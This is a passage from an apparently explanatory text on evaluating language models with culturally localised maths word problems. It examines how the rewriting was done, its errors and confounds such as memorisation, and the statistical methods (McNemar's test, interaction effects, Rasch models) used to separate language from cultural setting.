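Both selective methods were also trained to decide when to translate using maths and science questions originally written in English. Translating these questions back into English rarely removes anything the answer depends on. If such a system has difficulty with a question about a Swahili proverb, it might use a translation that loses the wording the question is about. Neither team tested its method on questions of that kind.

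## Rewriting word problems with local names, goods and money

Giving a model the question in English leaves the American setting in place. To test whether the setting matters, researchers need the same problems with local content, which form the bottom row of the four-cell grid. A person could localise a few hundred problems by hand, but the GSM8K test has 1,319 and every country needs its own version. Several teams therefore localise problems by search and replace, and use language models for much of the work.

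### The substitution procedure

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, rewrote GSM8K for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. The text stays in English, as in the bottom left-hand cell of the grid. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the cultural entities, such as names, foods, places and currencies. The team marked these by hand in 200 problems, then gave GPT-4o seven worked examples and had it mark the whole test.
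2. Replace each entity with a placeholder that records its type, such as "person name" or "food items". The final list had 54 types. In 121 problems there was nothing to replace, which left 1,198.
3. Build a dictionary of local entries for each country. The team collected these from web searches, Wikipedia and blogs. Personal names needed the most entries, since they appear in 87.1% of the problems.
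4. Map each placeholder to the entity it came from, so that every mention of Lisa gets the same new name.
5. Fill in the placeholders with a script, leaving all the numbers alone.
6. Check the results.

For the first check, two of the researchers reviewed GPT-4o's tagging of 130 randomly chosen problems. One judged the tagging fully correct in 73.8% of the problems, and the other in 79.2%. If the sample was typical, about 250 to 315 of the 1,198 problems had at least one tagging mistake at that stage.

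If a script replaces a dollar sign but misses the word "dollars" in the last sentence, it can spoil the problem, because the price is then in one currency and the answer is expected in another. cApStAn's *General Adaptation and Translation Notes* warns translators of international school tests to change a name or currency everywhere it appears, including in illustrations.

Karim and colleagues then improved the prompt, had GPT-4o recheck every problem, and read the whole set themselves. They give no accuracy figure for the corrected version, and some errors remain. In a Moldovan problem, Aleksandr mows the lawn, "which took her 4 hours". The script had replaced Amalia with a man's name but did not change the pronoun.

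The checkers also need to know the place. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure to make Indian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and "African" versions, with Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria combined in the "African" one. The three checkers were all computer science graduate students of Indian origin. They could confirm that the numbers hadn't changed, but were less able to judge whether a scene would seem natural in Korea.

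### Sixty-four sai bhaji

In one GSM8K problem, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars door to door. Lisa sells three and a half boxes, Peter sells four and a half, and together they sell 64 bars. The question is how many bars are in a box. They sell eight boxes in total, so each box holds 8 bars.

In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 "Sai bhaji" door to door, and the question is how many Sai bhaji are in a box. Sai bhaji is a Sindhi curry of lentils, spinach and other vegetables. People don't normally count curries, so the reader has to imagine 64 portions, packed eight to a box and sold by the half box.

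The arithmetic still works, and a solver who ignores the food will get 8. But the problem makes less sense than the original, especially to someone in Pakistan who knows the dish. A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has trouble with Pakistani culture, because a Pakistani teacher would be unlikely to write the problem that way.

The placeholder type "food items" is too broad because it includes stews, and the problem needs a food that comes in separate pieces and in boxes. The Pakistani dictionary contains suitable sweets, such as ladoo and barfi, but it lists them under pastries and desserts, so they weren't among the script's options.

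In another problem, a pet shop has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds, with 48 legs in total. The Somali version replaces them with 5 maroodi (elephants), 2 shabeel (leopards) and 10 gorgor (vultures). The answer is still 48, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook gorgor for giraffes and counted 68 legs.

The rest of the problem is in English, so the solver now has to know three Somali words to understand what had been an incidental detail. The rewrite was meant to change only the setting, but it also changed the language. Karim and colleagues found that models generally scored somewhat lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and items like these make such a drop harder to interpret.

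### Why money is the hardest thing to replace

A currency sign appears in 31.8% of the 1,198 problems. The two obvious ways to localise a price both change more than the problem's setting.

One way to localize the money in a word problem is to change the currency and keep the number. Janet's $2 duck eggs then sell for 2 Pakistani rupees each, which is less than one US cent. She still makes 18 a day, but the price is absurdly low. How realistic the new price is depends on the currency. In another problem, plane tickets cost $5,000 each. A price of 5,000 Solomon Islands dollars, or about US$600, is believable, but 5,000 Pakistani rupees is less than US$20.

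The second option is to convert the price. At about 280 rupees to the dollar, an egg costs 560 rupees and Janet makes 5,040 rupees a day. The price is now realistic, but 9 × 560 is harder than 9 × 2, and the answer key has to change.

Changing the numbers in a problem can lower scores by itself. *MGSM-Pro* replaces names or numbers in MGSM problems while keeping their structure. Changing only the names made little difference, but with new numbers, GPT-4.1's accuracy in English fell from 96.4% to 81.5% and GPT-5's from 96.8% to 92.8%. The new numbers were not currency conversions, and the models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make any new numbers look harder. Still, if a tester converted prices to local currency and scores fell, it would be hard to tell whether the setting or the arithmetic was responsible.

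Karim et al. and Tomar et al. both kept the original numbers. This may have caused GPT-4o's error on a problem about filling a pool of 120 cubic feet at $.1 per cubic foot, which costs $12. The Haitian version gives the price as "HTG .1", or a tenth of a gourde, but GPT-4o treated it as 1 gourde and answered 120. Karim et al. suggest that the model defaulted to a whole number because inflation has made decimal amounts of gourdes rare.

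A simpler possibility is that formatting caused the model's errors. Their script left stray spaces around punctuation in several problems, turning ".75" into ". 75" in one from Suriname. In "HTG .1", the model may have read the dot as the end of an abbreviation. Writing the price as "0.10 gourdes" would show whether the currency or the formatting caused the trouble.

Like PISA, the international mathematics and science test TIMSS avoids the choice by using an imaginary currency, the zed, as IEA's *Teaching and Learning Mathematics with Meaning* (2026) notes. But zeds don't help a researcher who wants to know how models handle Pakistani prices. A human writer can also keep the number and change the goods to something that costs that much.

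### Units, numerals and relatives

Units of measurement pose the same problem as money. Haiti officially uses the metric system, but the pool in the Haitian version is still measured in feet because the 54 types don't include units. Tomar and colleagues told their model to change units but not values. Taken literally, that instruction would turn a pool 5 feet deep into one 5 metres deep. Replacing feet and inches with metres and centimetres would also change the answer to a problem that converts between them, because a foot has 12 inches and a metre has 100 centimetres.

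Changing how numbers are written can cause misreadings, even though it doesn't affect the arithmetic. cApStAn advises translators who use decimal commas to check every decimal number in the material. A number they miss may be ambiguous, like the French 2.000 that a scoring script read as 2.

Kinship terms can change the answer. In the problem about plane tickets, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway. Tickets cost $5,000 each, the hotel costs $1,800 a night after a price rise, and "they" stay for three days. The answer key gives 2 × 5,000 + 3 × 1,800 = $15,400, which is correct only if Tom goes too.

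In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives the getaway to her *tambu man*, or father-in-law, at Christmas. GPT-4o counted him as the only traveller and answered 10,400. Karim and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with non-Western family structures. But someone who gives a wife an anniversary trip usually goes along, and Mary may well stay at home when the trip is for her father-in-law. The word "they" suggests two travellers, but the swap removed the main reason to assume two, so the new story barely supports the answer key. Asking the same question with the English word "father-in-law" would show whether the unfamiliar term contributed to the error.

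### A framework that replaces less

In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) replace only the names of people, organisations and currencies, because they found that swapping foods and animals tended to produce sentences that made little sense in context. Their framework starts from AfriMGSM, a set of human translations of MGSM, and covers 18 languages, most of them African languages with little training text.

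In one problem, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. A language model picks out the two names and the currency from the English text. A program then looks up replacements in lists compiled by volunteers, who chose names that suit either sex so that pronouns would still fit. In the new English version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. The model then receives the original English and its Swahili translation, and makes the same replacements in the Swahili.

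The program checks that the old names are gone, the new ones are present and the rest of the sentence has hardly changed. If a check fails, it keeps the ordinary translation. Each problem may contain only one currency, which prevents conversion errors but doesn't make the amounts realistic. For example, a hundred Kenyan or Tanzanian shillings is worth less than one US dollar, so it would be odd to lend that amount at monthly interest.

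About 86% of the 250 test problems contained at least one of the three kinds of entity, which left about 35 with nothing to localise. Karim and colleagues, who used a much longer list of entity types, found nothing to replace in 9% of GSM8K problems and removed them. Azime and colleagues kept their unchanged problems, which makes any effect of localisation look smaller. If accuracy fell by 5 points on the problems that changed, it would fall by only 4.3 points on the whole test.

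Three annotators found that the framework localised problems much more reliably than a model that was simply told to localise them. However, they checked only whether the English names and currencies had gone from the intermediate English version, which gives little evidence of whether the final Swahili was natural. The framework also sometimes confused people with organisations, as in "Dr. Wertz's School".

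Azime and colleagues then tested six models, which had to answer without showing their steps. In the African languages, every model except Gemma 2 did better on the plain translations than on the localised versions, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell by as much as 9%. In English, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better with the local names and currencies than with the original ones.

Local content may therefore be a disadvantage only when combined with an African language, which is the kind of interaction the four-cell grid can detect. But the versions were also made differently. The program only swapped words in the English sentences, while a model edited the sentences in the other languages and may have damaged them.

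The team also trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on a mixture of translated and localised problems. Afterwards, Llama scored higher on the localised test than on the translated one in 14 of 17 languages, and Gemma did so in 16. This is weak evidence that the training helped, because all the differences were under 2 points, or five problems out of 250, and the reported results come from different amounts of training in different languages. In Hausa, for example, the reported result for Gemma comes from training on 10,000 examples, after which it scored 0.4 points higher on the localised test. After training on 1,000 examples, it scored 2.5 points higher on the translated test.

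### What models change when they choose for themselves

Teachers and test-makers can also ask a model to adapt a problem freely instead of using the dictionaries. For *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) gave 60 GSM8K problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told the model to act as a primary school teacher, translate the problem and adapt it to the culture of the pupils' country. The prompts paired India with Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, Pakistan with Sindhi and Urdu, and Italy with Sicilian and Italian. The researchers then labelled how the models had handled 6,489 entities across the 1,260 resulting translations.

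The models replaced 95.7% of personal names, 94.3% of currency names and 86.5% of foods with local equivalents. They were much less consistent with units of measurement, keeping 44.6% and localising 38.4%. They always kept school grades such as "third-graders", although the equivalent is "Class 3" in Pakistan and "Standard 3" in India.

Some replacements were wrong for the place. The Bengali prompt specified pupils in India, but 77 of 101 currency replacements used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. All the Hindi currency replacements used Indian rupees. One Bengali version replaced a Western song with Bangladesh's national anthem. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-finding competition for Eid, a Muslim festival that has no such custom.

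Suchdev and Lovato don't give an overall error rate because they labeled what changed, not whether the change was appropriate. Neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so they consulted colleagues about unclear cases. Suchdev and Lovato also didn't test whether the rewritten problems still had the same answers. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

The three models treated an entity in the same way, for example by localising it, in 62.5% of cases, but they chose the same wording in only 33.5%. Different choices can be equally good, since Giulia and Sofia are both Italian names, but two test-makers who used different models would produce different tests of the same culture.

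Each model also drew on a narrow range of replacements. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with entropy, which is higher for a more varied set. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. For personal names the average drop was 2.64 bits, which is like choosing evenly from a list about one-sixth as long. Azime and colleagues and *MGSM-Pro* both used lists from native speakers, which let a test-maker control the range of names as well as the region they come from. In *MGSM-Pro*, for example, a native annotator suggested Zainabu to replace Carla, a name that the Swahili MGSM had kept from the English.

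## What local rewriting does to accuracy

Karim et al. and Tomar et al. both tested models on their localised GSM8K problems, and most models scored lower than on the originals. All the problems were in English, so translation errors can't explain the drops. It is less clear whether unfamiliar culture explains them, because the rewriting also changed other things.

### Fourteen models and six countries

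Karim and colleagues gave 14 models the 1,198 original problems and the versions localised for six countries. Each model tried each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Every model scored lower on every country's version than on the originals. The average drop ranged from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Pakistan and Somalia.

They report individual drops ranging from 0.3 points, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Haitian version, to 5.9 points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the Somali version. Their full results also include a larger drop of 6.3 points, for Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

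The three-answer rule can make a small change look larger. If a model has a 99% chance of solving any original problem and a 98% chance of solving any rewritten one, its chance of three right answers is 0.99³, or 97.0%, for an original and 0.98³, or 94.1%, for a rewrite. A drop of one point per attempt becomes almost three. The effect is smaller in practice because some problems are much harder for models than others and models tend to repeat their mistakes. Still, a 2-point drop under this rule would probably be smaller if each question were asked only once.

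### McNemar's test

A difference of a few points could be due to chance, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Both teams checked for this with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other.

Suppose a model solves 40 problems only in the original and 20 only in the rewrite. Its score drops by 20 problems, or 1.7 points out of 1,198 problems. If rewriting made no difference, each of those 60 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from 30–30:

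χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

Here b is the number of problems solved only in the original and c the number solved only in the rewrite. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 100 tries (p ≈ 0.01), which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Tomar and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a common correction for small counts. With that correction, χ² would be 6.02 and p would be 0.014. Karim and colleagues' p-values match an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using χ².

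A drop of the same size can be statistically significant for one model but not for another. GPT-4o solved 40 problems only in the original and 18 only in the Moldovan version, a drop of 1.8 points (p = 0.005). Phi-3 Medium also dropped 1.8 points on the Somali version, but it solved 124 problems only in the original and 103 only in the Somali version (p = 0.18). Its results changed so often in both directions that chance could easily have produced the difference of 21 problems.

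The table shows the results for eight of the 14 models, with drops in percentage points.

| Model | Score on originals | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Countries with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3 |
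| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6 |

Across all 14 models, 51 of the 84 comparisons are significant, and chance alone would produce about four, so these models really did do worse on these rewrites. Even a strong model can lose accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% on the originals but significantly lower on the rewrites for all six countries.

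Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba are the only models whose accuracy didn't drop significantly on any version. Mistral trained Saba on text from the Middle East and South Asia, and Karim and colleagues suggest that this familiarity helped it with the Pakistani problems. But Saba's net loss was about the same on the Pakistani version (three problems) as on the Haitian one (four). Knowledge of Pakistan therefore probably didn't help it much, and it may just be less sensitive to rewriting.

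### Five settings and five prompts

Tomar and colleagues tested six open models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and five localised versions of them, averaging the results over five prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average drop, at 13 points on the African version. Google's Gemma 3 27B gained 1.3 points on the Chinese version and less than a point on the African and Japanese ones. Tomar and colleagues interpret these gains as cultural robustness, but the model also lost 11 points on the Indian version.

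These averages depend heavily on a few unusual scores. The table gives each prompt's accuracy in per cent. The "short notes" prompt tells the model to use at most five words per step.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, African | Gemma 3 27B, original | Gemma 3 27B, Chinese | Gemma 3 27B, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.0 | 59.8 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 56.9 |
| One worked example | 75.1 | 71.3 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 |
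| Step by step | 74.7 | 72.7 | 86.1 | 91.5 | 82.2 |
| Step by step, with an example | 77.0 | 33.2 | 85.0 | 91.1 | 81.7 |
| Short notes, with an example | 70.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 87.1 |

Llama solved over 70% of the African problems with three of the prompts and 33.2% with another. Unfamiliar names can't explain this gap, because the names were the same in all the prompts. Without the 33.2% result, the average drop in accuracy is 5 points instead of 13.

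Gemma's gains also appear only when it was told to think step by step. With that prompt, it did unusually badly on the original problems, which makes its results on the Chinese version look better by comparison. With the other three prompts, it did worse on all five localised versions than on the originals.

Answer extraction may have caused some of these swings. Tomar and colleagues told the models to write the final answer after four hash signs. Gemma 2 9B scored 9.0% on the original problems when given only the question, but 75.2% when also given a worked example. The example probably showed the model where to put its answer, since adding three balls to two is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic.

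Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B has steadier results when given an example. It scored 93.8% on the originals and between 89.9% and 91.7% on the localised versions. These drops of about 2 to 4 points are close to those Karim and colleagues found.

One problem suggests that some errors have a source other than culture. Jim watches television for two hours and reads for half as long, three times a week, and the task is to find his total over four weeks, which is 36 hours. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from Mistral, solved the original, but in all five localised versions it left out "three times a week" and answered 12 hours. Five different cultures are unlikely to have caused the same omission. All five versions came from one template, so a sentence missing from the template would explain it. Mixtral may also have memorised the solution to the original.

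### Which errors the rewriting added

Karim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to cultural misunderstandings, such as GPT-4o's mistakes about the tenth of a gourde and the father-in-law's plane ticket. Models made the same ticket error in the Pakistani version, where the traveller is a *jija*, or brother-in-law. Both errors could have other causes, as the previous section explained.

Some of their other examples have no visible connection with culture:

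- In a Somali version, the script replaced "beach" with *tuulo*, a Somali word for a village. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly worked out how many people were there each day, then added 50, 70, 140 and 240 and got 400 instead of 500.
- In a version from Suriname, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. Claude 3.5 Sonnet subtracted the missing quarter and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, so it bought 9 bags for 16 guests instead of 12.
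- In a Moldovan version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a pupil had scored 41 points in a history test, but gave 3 as its final answer.

Karim and colleagues had a language model sort 18,887 wrong answers by type of error. It classed 54.7% as errors of mathematical reasoning and 34.5% as errors of calculation. Only 8.5% were openly cultural, with 4.5% involving family relationships and 4.0% involving currencies or units.

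The 8.5% is the wrong figure for judging how much culture mattered, because the count includes errors on the original problems, and most errors on the rewrites are ones a model would have made anyway. The additional errors explain the drop. On average across the six countries, each localised version produced about 440 more errors than the originals did. About 190 of these, or 43%, involved currencies, units or relationships.

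That figure is also doubtful. Among more than 2,300 errors on the original problems, the labelling model found no currency or unit errors and no misinterpreted problems. In each localised version, it found about 100 or more currency or unit errors and at least 23 misinterpreted problems. It is hard to believe that 14 models never confused a unit or misread a problem in the originals. The labelling model may be more likely to label a mistake as a currency error when the question mentions an unfamiliar currency.

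The totals are also inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 87% and 91% on the seven versions, which implies about 1,000 errors, but the classification lists 3,276. That is slightly more than it lists for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored between 58% and 64%. Karim and colleagues checked 50 labels by hand and found them largely accurate, but this wouldn't reveal a wrong total. So neither the 8.5% nor the 43% is a good estimate of how much of the drop is cultural.

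They also counted what the problems refer to, without using the error labels. References to money and commerce appear in 35.2% of the problems but in 44.8% of the wrong answers. For food and drink, the figures are 14.4% and 22.2%. References to people, mostly names, are slightly less common in the wrong answers than in the problems. This suggests that money and food caused more trouble than names. However, problems about prices may be harder to begin with, and ruling that out would require the same count for the original problems.

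### Other causes and the missing control

At least three things besides culture could make a model do worse on a localised problem:

- The model may have memorised the original, since GSM8K is public. A model that has seen Janet's 16 eggs and the answer 18 has an advantage that it loses, at least in part, when Janet gets a new name.
- The rewriting may have damaged the problem. A reader has to work harder when Aleksandr mows "her" lawn or somebody sells curry by the box.
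- The new text may be longer for the model. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they tend to split unfamiliar names into more fragments. The Moldovan version of the lawn problem has 109 tokens and the original has 104.

The extra tokens are probably the least important of these. A 5% increase in length is small, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that it affected the reasoning. Memorisation and damage are more serious. McNemar's test can't separate either from a cultural effect, because both make a model more likely to solve only the original than only the rewrite.

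These experiments lack a third version, in which the script replaces the original American details with other familiar American ones. Lisa and Peter, who sell chocolate bars, might become Emily and Mark, who sell granola bars. A model that had memorised the original would lose some of its advantage on this version too, although nothing in the problem is culturally unfamiliar.

Suppose a model scores 92% on the originals, 90.5% on the new American versions and 90% on the Pakistani ones. Rewriting itself would then account for 1.5 points of the 2-point drop, and the Pakistani setting for at most 0.5. To serve as a control, the American versions would have to be made with the same script and the same broad categories, so that they suffered similar damage. For example, if the "food items" category lets the script replace chocolate bars with *sai bhaji*, it should also let the script replace them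 with clam chowder.

### GSM-Symbolic

An earlier paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), came close to providing this control. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with other common names and new numbers. Among the 25 models tested, Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the 100 originals and averaged 79.1% across the new versions, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%.

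They then changed the names (of people, places, foods and currencies) and the numbers separately. The average score on the new versions was much closer to the original score when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Replacing familiar details with other familiar details therefore reduced these models' accuracy relatively little. This is some evidence that memorised names don't fully explain what Karim and colleagues found, but it isn't conclusive, because the two teams used mostly different models and scored them differently.

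Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested two explanations for the drops in accuracy. Some test problems may have been in the models' training data, and the models may have been imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning logically. The results were too weak to support the conclusion many people drew from them, that language models can't really reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, since a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. Their statistical model therefore gave each template its own baseline difficulty:

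log-odds(correct) = α + β × V + u

V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, β is the effect of the change, and u adjusts for the template. In this analysis, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined the number ranges and judged the increase too small to matter. When Długosz's team added number size to its analysis, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight remaining models, so part of what looked like failed reasoning was due to harder arithmetic.

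The size of the numbers did not explain the drop in accuracy for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. The drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and the only explanation they could find was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. Memorisation therefore remains a plausible cause for some models.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, especially with only 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test and found that most of the drops were significant, but they acknowledge that their results would not be significant under some critics' assumptions. The models Długosz and colleagues tested are also small and now old, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These experiments show how rewriting can mislead a tester, but they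 are poor evidence about current models.

### New names and new numbers in MGSM-Pro

*MGSM-Pro* uses newer models and reports exact scores for changed names. It covers nine languages and creates five new versions of each of 248 MGSM problems. Native speakers supplied names of people, places and pets that suit each language. In English, the new names are presumably as familiar to a model as the old ones, so the English results are close to the missing control.

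The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 18 models.

| Model | English, original | English, new names | English, new numbers | Swahili, original | Swahili, local names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
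| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 95.0 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 |

New names in English lowered these models' accuracy by 1.5 points on average, or about four problems out of 248. The models might have memorised those four problems, or the templates might have spoilt them, and in neither case would culture be the reason for the drop. Local names in Swahili lowered the same models' accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

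Karim and colleagues found average drops of 1.8 to 2.5 points, under a scoring rule that can enlarge them. If changing names hurt their models as much as it hurt those in *MGSM-Pro*, most of the drop could be explained without culture. This comparison is rough because the models, problems and prompts differ. *MGSM-Pro* also doesn't change foods or currencies, which were overrepresented in the wrong answers Karim and colleagues collected. Unfamiliar foods and currencies may therefore still have a real effect, but unfamiliar names seem to matter very little.

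A few older models behaved less predictably. With new names, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell 9.8 points in English but rose 5.8 points in Chinese. Testing only that model in English would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

New numbers had a much larger effect. They lowered accuracy in English by 13.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.6 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Memorised answers could explain such a drop, but so could harder arithmetic. The team had GPT-5.4 label Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on the problems with new numbers. It found an arithmetic error in 14.8% of the English answers, a logical error in 4.8% and a misunderstanding of the language in 0.8%. (An answer could have more than one label.) When Gemini 2.5 Flash made a mistake, then, it had usually understood the problem but miscalculated. The testers had also switched off extended reasoning where they could, which gave the models less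 room to check their arithmetic.

In Twi, a language of Ghana, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash misunderstood the language in 39.2% of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 10.8%. Its arithmetic was no worse than in English. For Chinese and Yoruba, two native speakers each checked the error labels and agreed with at least 90% of them for every type of error.

*MGSM-Pro* also shows how easily automatic rewriting can damage problems in some languages. To make the templates, Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the names and numbers in each translated problem and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Native speakers then spent almost 12 hours per language correcting its work. The table gives the percentage of templates they had to correct.

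| Language | Templates corrected |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.4% |
| French | 7.6% |
| Japanese | 9.2% |
| Amharic | 67.2% |
| Twi | 70.4% |
| Yoruba | 70.8% |
| Igbo | 71.2% |
| Swahili | 72.4% |

Some corrections only moved a bracket that enclosed one letter too many, but others kept a problem solvable. If the program misses one mention of a name, a problem about one person becomes a problem about two, and if it misses a number, the answer key no longer matches the problem. Without the corrections, models would get far more damaged problems in Swahili than in French, and a team could easily mistake the resulting gap in accuracy for weaker reasoning in Swahili.

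## Testing language and cultural content separately

To find out whether American content lowers a model's accuracy more in Swahili than in English, researchers need scores from all four cells of the grid, or something close to them.

### From four scores to three effects

The scores used earlier to introduce the grid were invented, but they are enough to show the calculation.

| | English | Swahili | Gap |
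|---|---|---|---|
| US setting | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Kenyan setting | 91% | 89% | 2 points |

The effect of language is the average of the two gaps:

language = ½[(95 − 85) + (91 − 89)] = ½[10 + 2] = 6 points

The effect of setting is the average advantage of the US versions over the Kenyan ones:

setting = ½[(95 − 91) + (85 − 89)] = ½[4 − 4] = 0 points

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

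interaction = (95 − 85) − (91 − 89) = 10 − 2 = 8 points

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other, and a large one makes the averages misleading. Here the model scores 4 points lower with Kenyan content in English and 4 points higher with it in Swahili, so the average effect of setting is zero even though setting changes the score in both languages.

Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps. With 250 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is roughly how much it would typically change with a new set of similar questions. The interaction combines four accuracies, so its standard error is about 3.8 points if their errors are independent. An interaction of 8 points would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1 point would take about 3,600 questions per cell,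 although using versions of the same questions in every cell usually lowers that number.

### Everyday questions in seven languages

Ying and colleagues tested all four combinations of language and cultural content with questions about everyday life. They started from BLEnD, a test that applies the same template questions to many countries, such as which sports team is most popular, with a separate list of accepted answers for each country. Their seven languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese, a language of West Java. For each language other than English, they took 500 questions about a place where people speak it and 500 about the United States, and asked all 1,000 in both that language and English.

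The eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally did better on the American questions in every language. With questions in Spanish, for instance, Llama 3 70B scored 79.6% on American life and 72.0% on life in Spain, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% and 81.0%. This gap is hard to interpret because changing the country also changes the answer, and the American answers may be easier to guess.

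Comparing languages on questions about one country avoids this problem, since the questions are the same. On questions about China, the models averaged 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and on questions about Indonesia they averaged 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. On American questions they did better in English. The effect of language therefore changed direction depending on the country. Llama 3 8B, one of the eight models, scored 77.1% on GSM8K problems in English and 60.2% in Chinese, so the higher Chinese scores on questions about China don't mean that the models were better at Chinese in general.

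On questions about Iran, the models scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute this to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in their training data. But Persian may still have helped the models recall facts about Iran. For example, a model that reads Persian badly might score 10 points lower in Persian than in English on American questions, but only 1 point lower on Iranian ones. The 9-point difference could come from Persian helping it recall facts about Iran.

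Translation may also explain the matching effect. In each setting, the original questions and answers are in the matching language, and the other version is a translation. A Chinese snack may have one name in Chinese and several spellings in English, and a model gets no credit for a spelling missing from the list of accepted answers. Four researchers checked a sample of the American questions that GPT-4o had translated into other languages and gave about 98% of them full marks. They did not check the English versions of the Chinese and Indonesian questions, on which the 8.8- and 15.7-point effects depend.

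Ying and colleagues also recorded which neurons (individual units of the network) were most active in two small models as they answered, and calculated the share that were active in, say, Chinese but not in English. In the languages where matching had helped, except Spanish, this share was usually higher for local questions than for American ones. This fits the idea that a language gives access to its own store of knowledge. But the support is weak, because the models' answers also differed between settings, and different words will activate different neurons.

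### A local advantage behind weaker language skills

The team behind *The Masked Advantage* tried to measure the kind of benefit that weak Persian could hide. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, with two pools of multiple-choice questions for each language:

- The culture-agnostic pool has 2,058 exam questions from GlobalMMLU that need no local knowledge. GlobalMMLU provides them in English and in each of the other languages.
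- The culture-specific pool comes from local exams and similar sources, with between 73 questions (Japanese) and 1,000 (Chinese, Hindi and Korean). Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English.

This is nearly the four-cell grid, with culture-agnostic questions in place of American ones. However, the two pools contain different questions, and equal drops in accuracy don't mean the same thing on easy questions as on hard ones. The team therefore converted accuracy into ability with a Rasch model, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale:

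P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Losing one unit of ability therefore lowers the chance by 15 percentage points on a question two units below the model's original ability, and by 23 points on a question one unit below it.

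For each language, every model gets four abilities, one for each pool in English and one for each pool in the local language. Each question has a single difficulty, which is the same in both languages. The team then calculated three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ<sub>agnostic, local</sub> − θ<sub>agnostic, English</sub>

LocalGap = θ<sub>specific, local</sub> − θ<sub>specific, English</sub>

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

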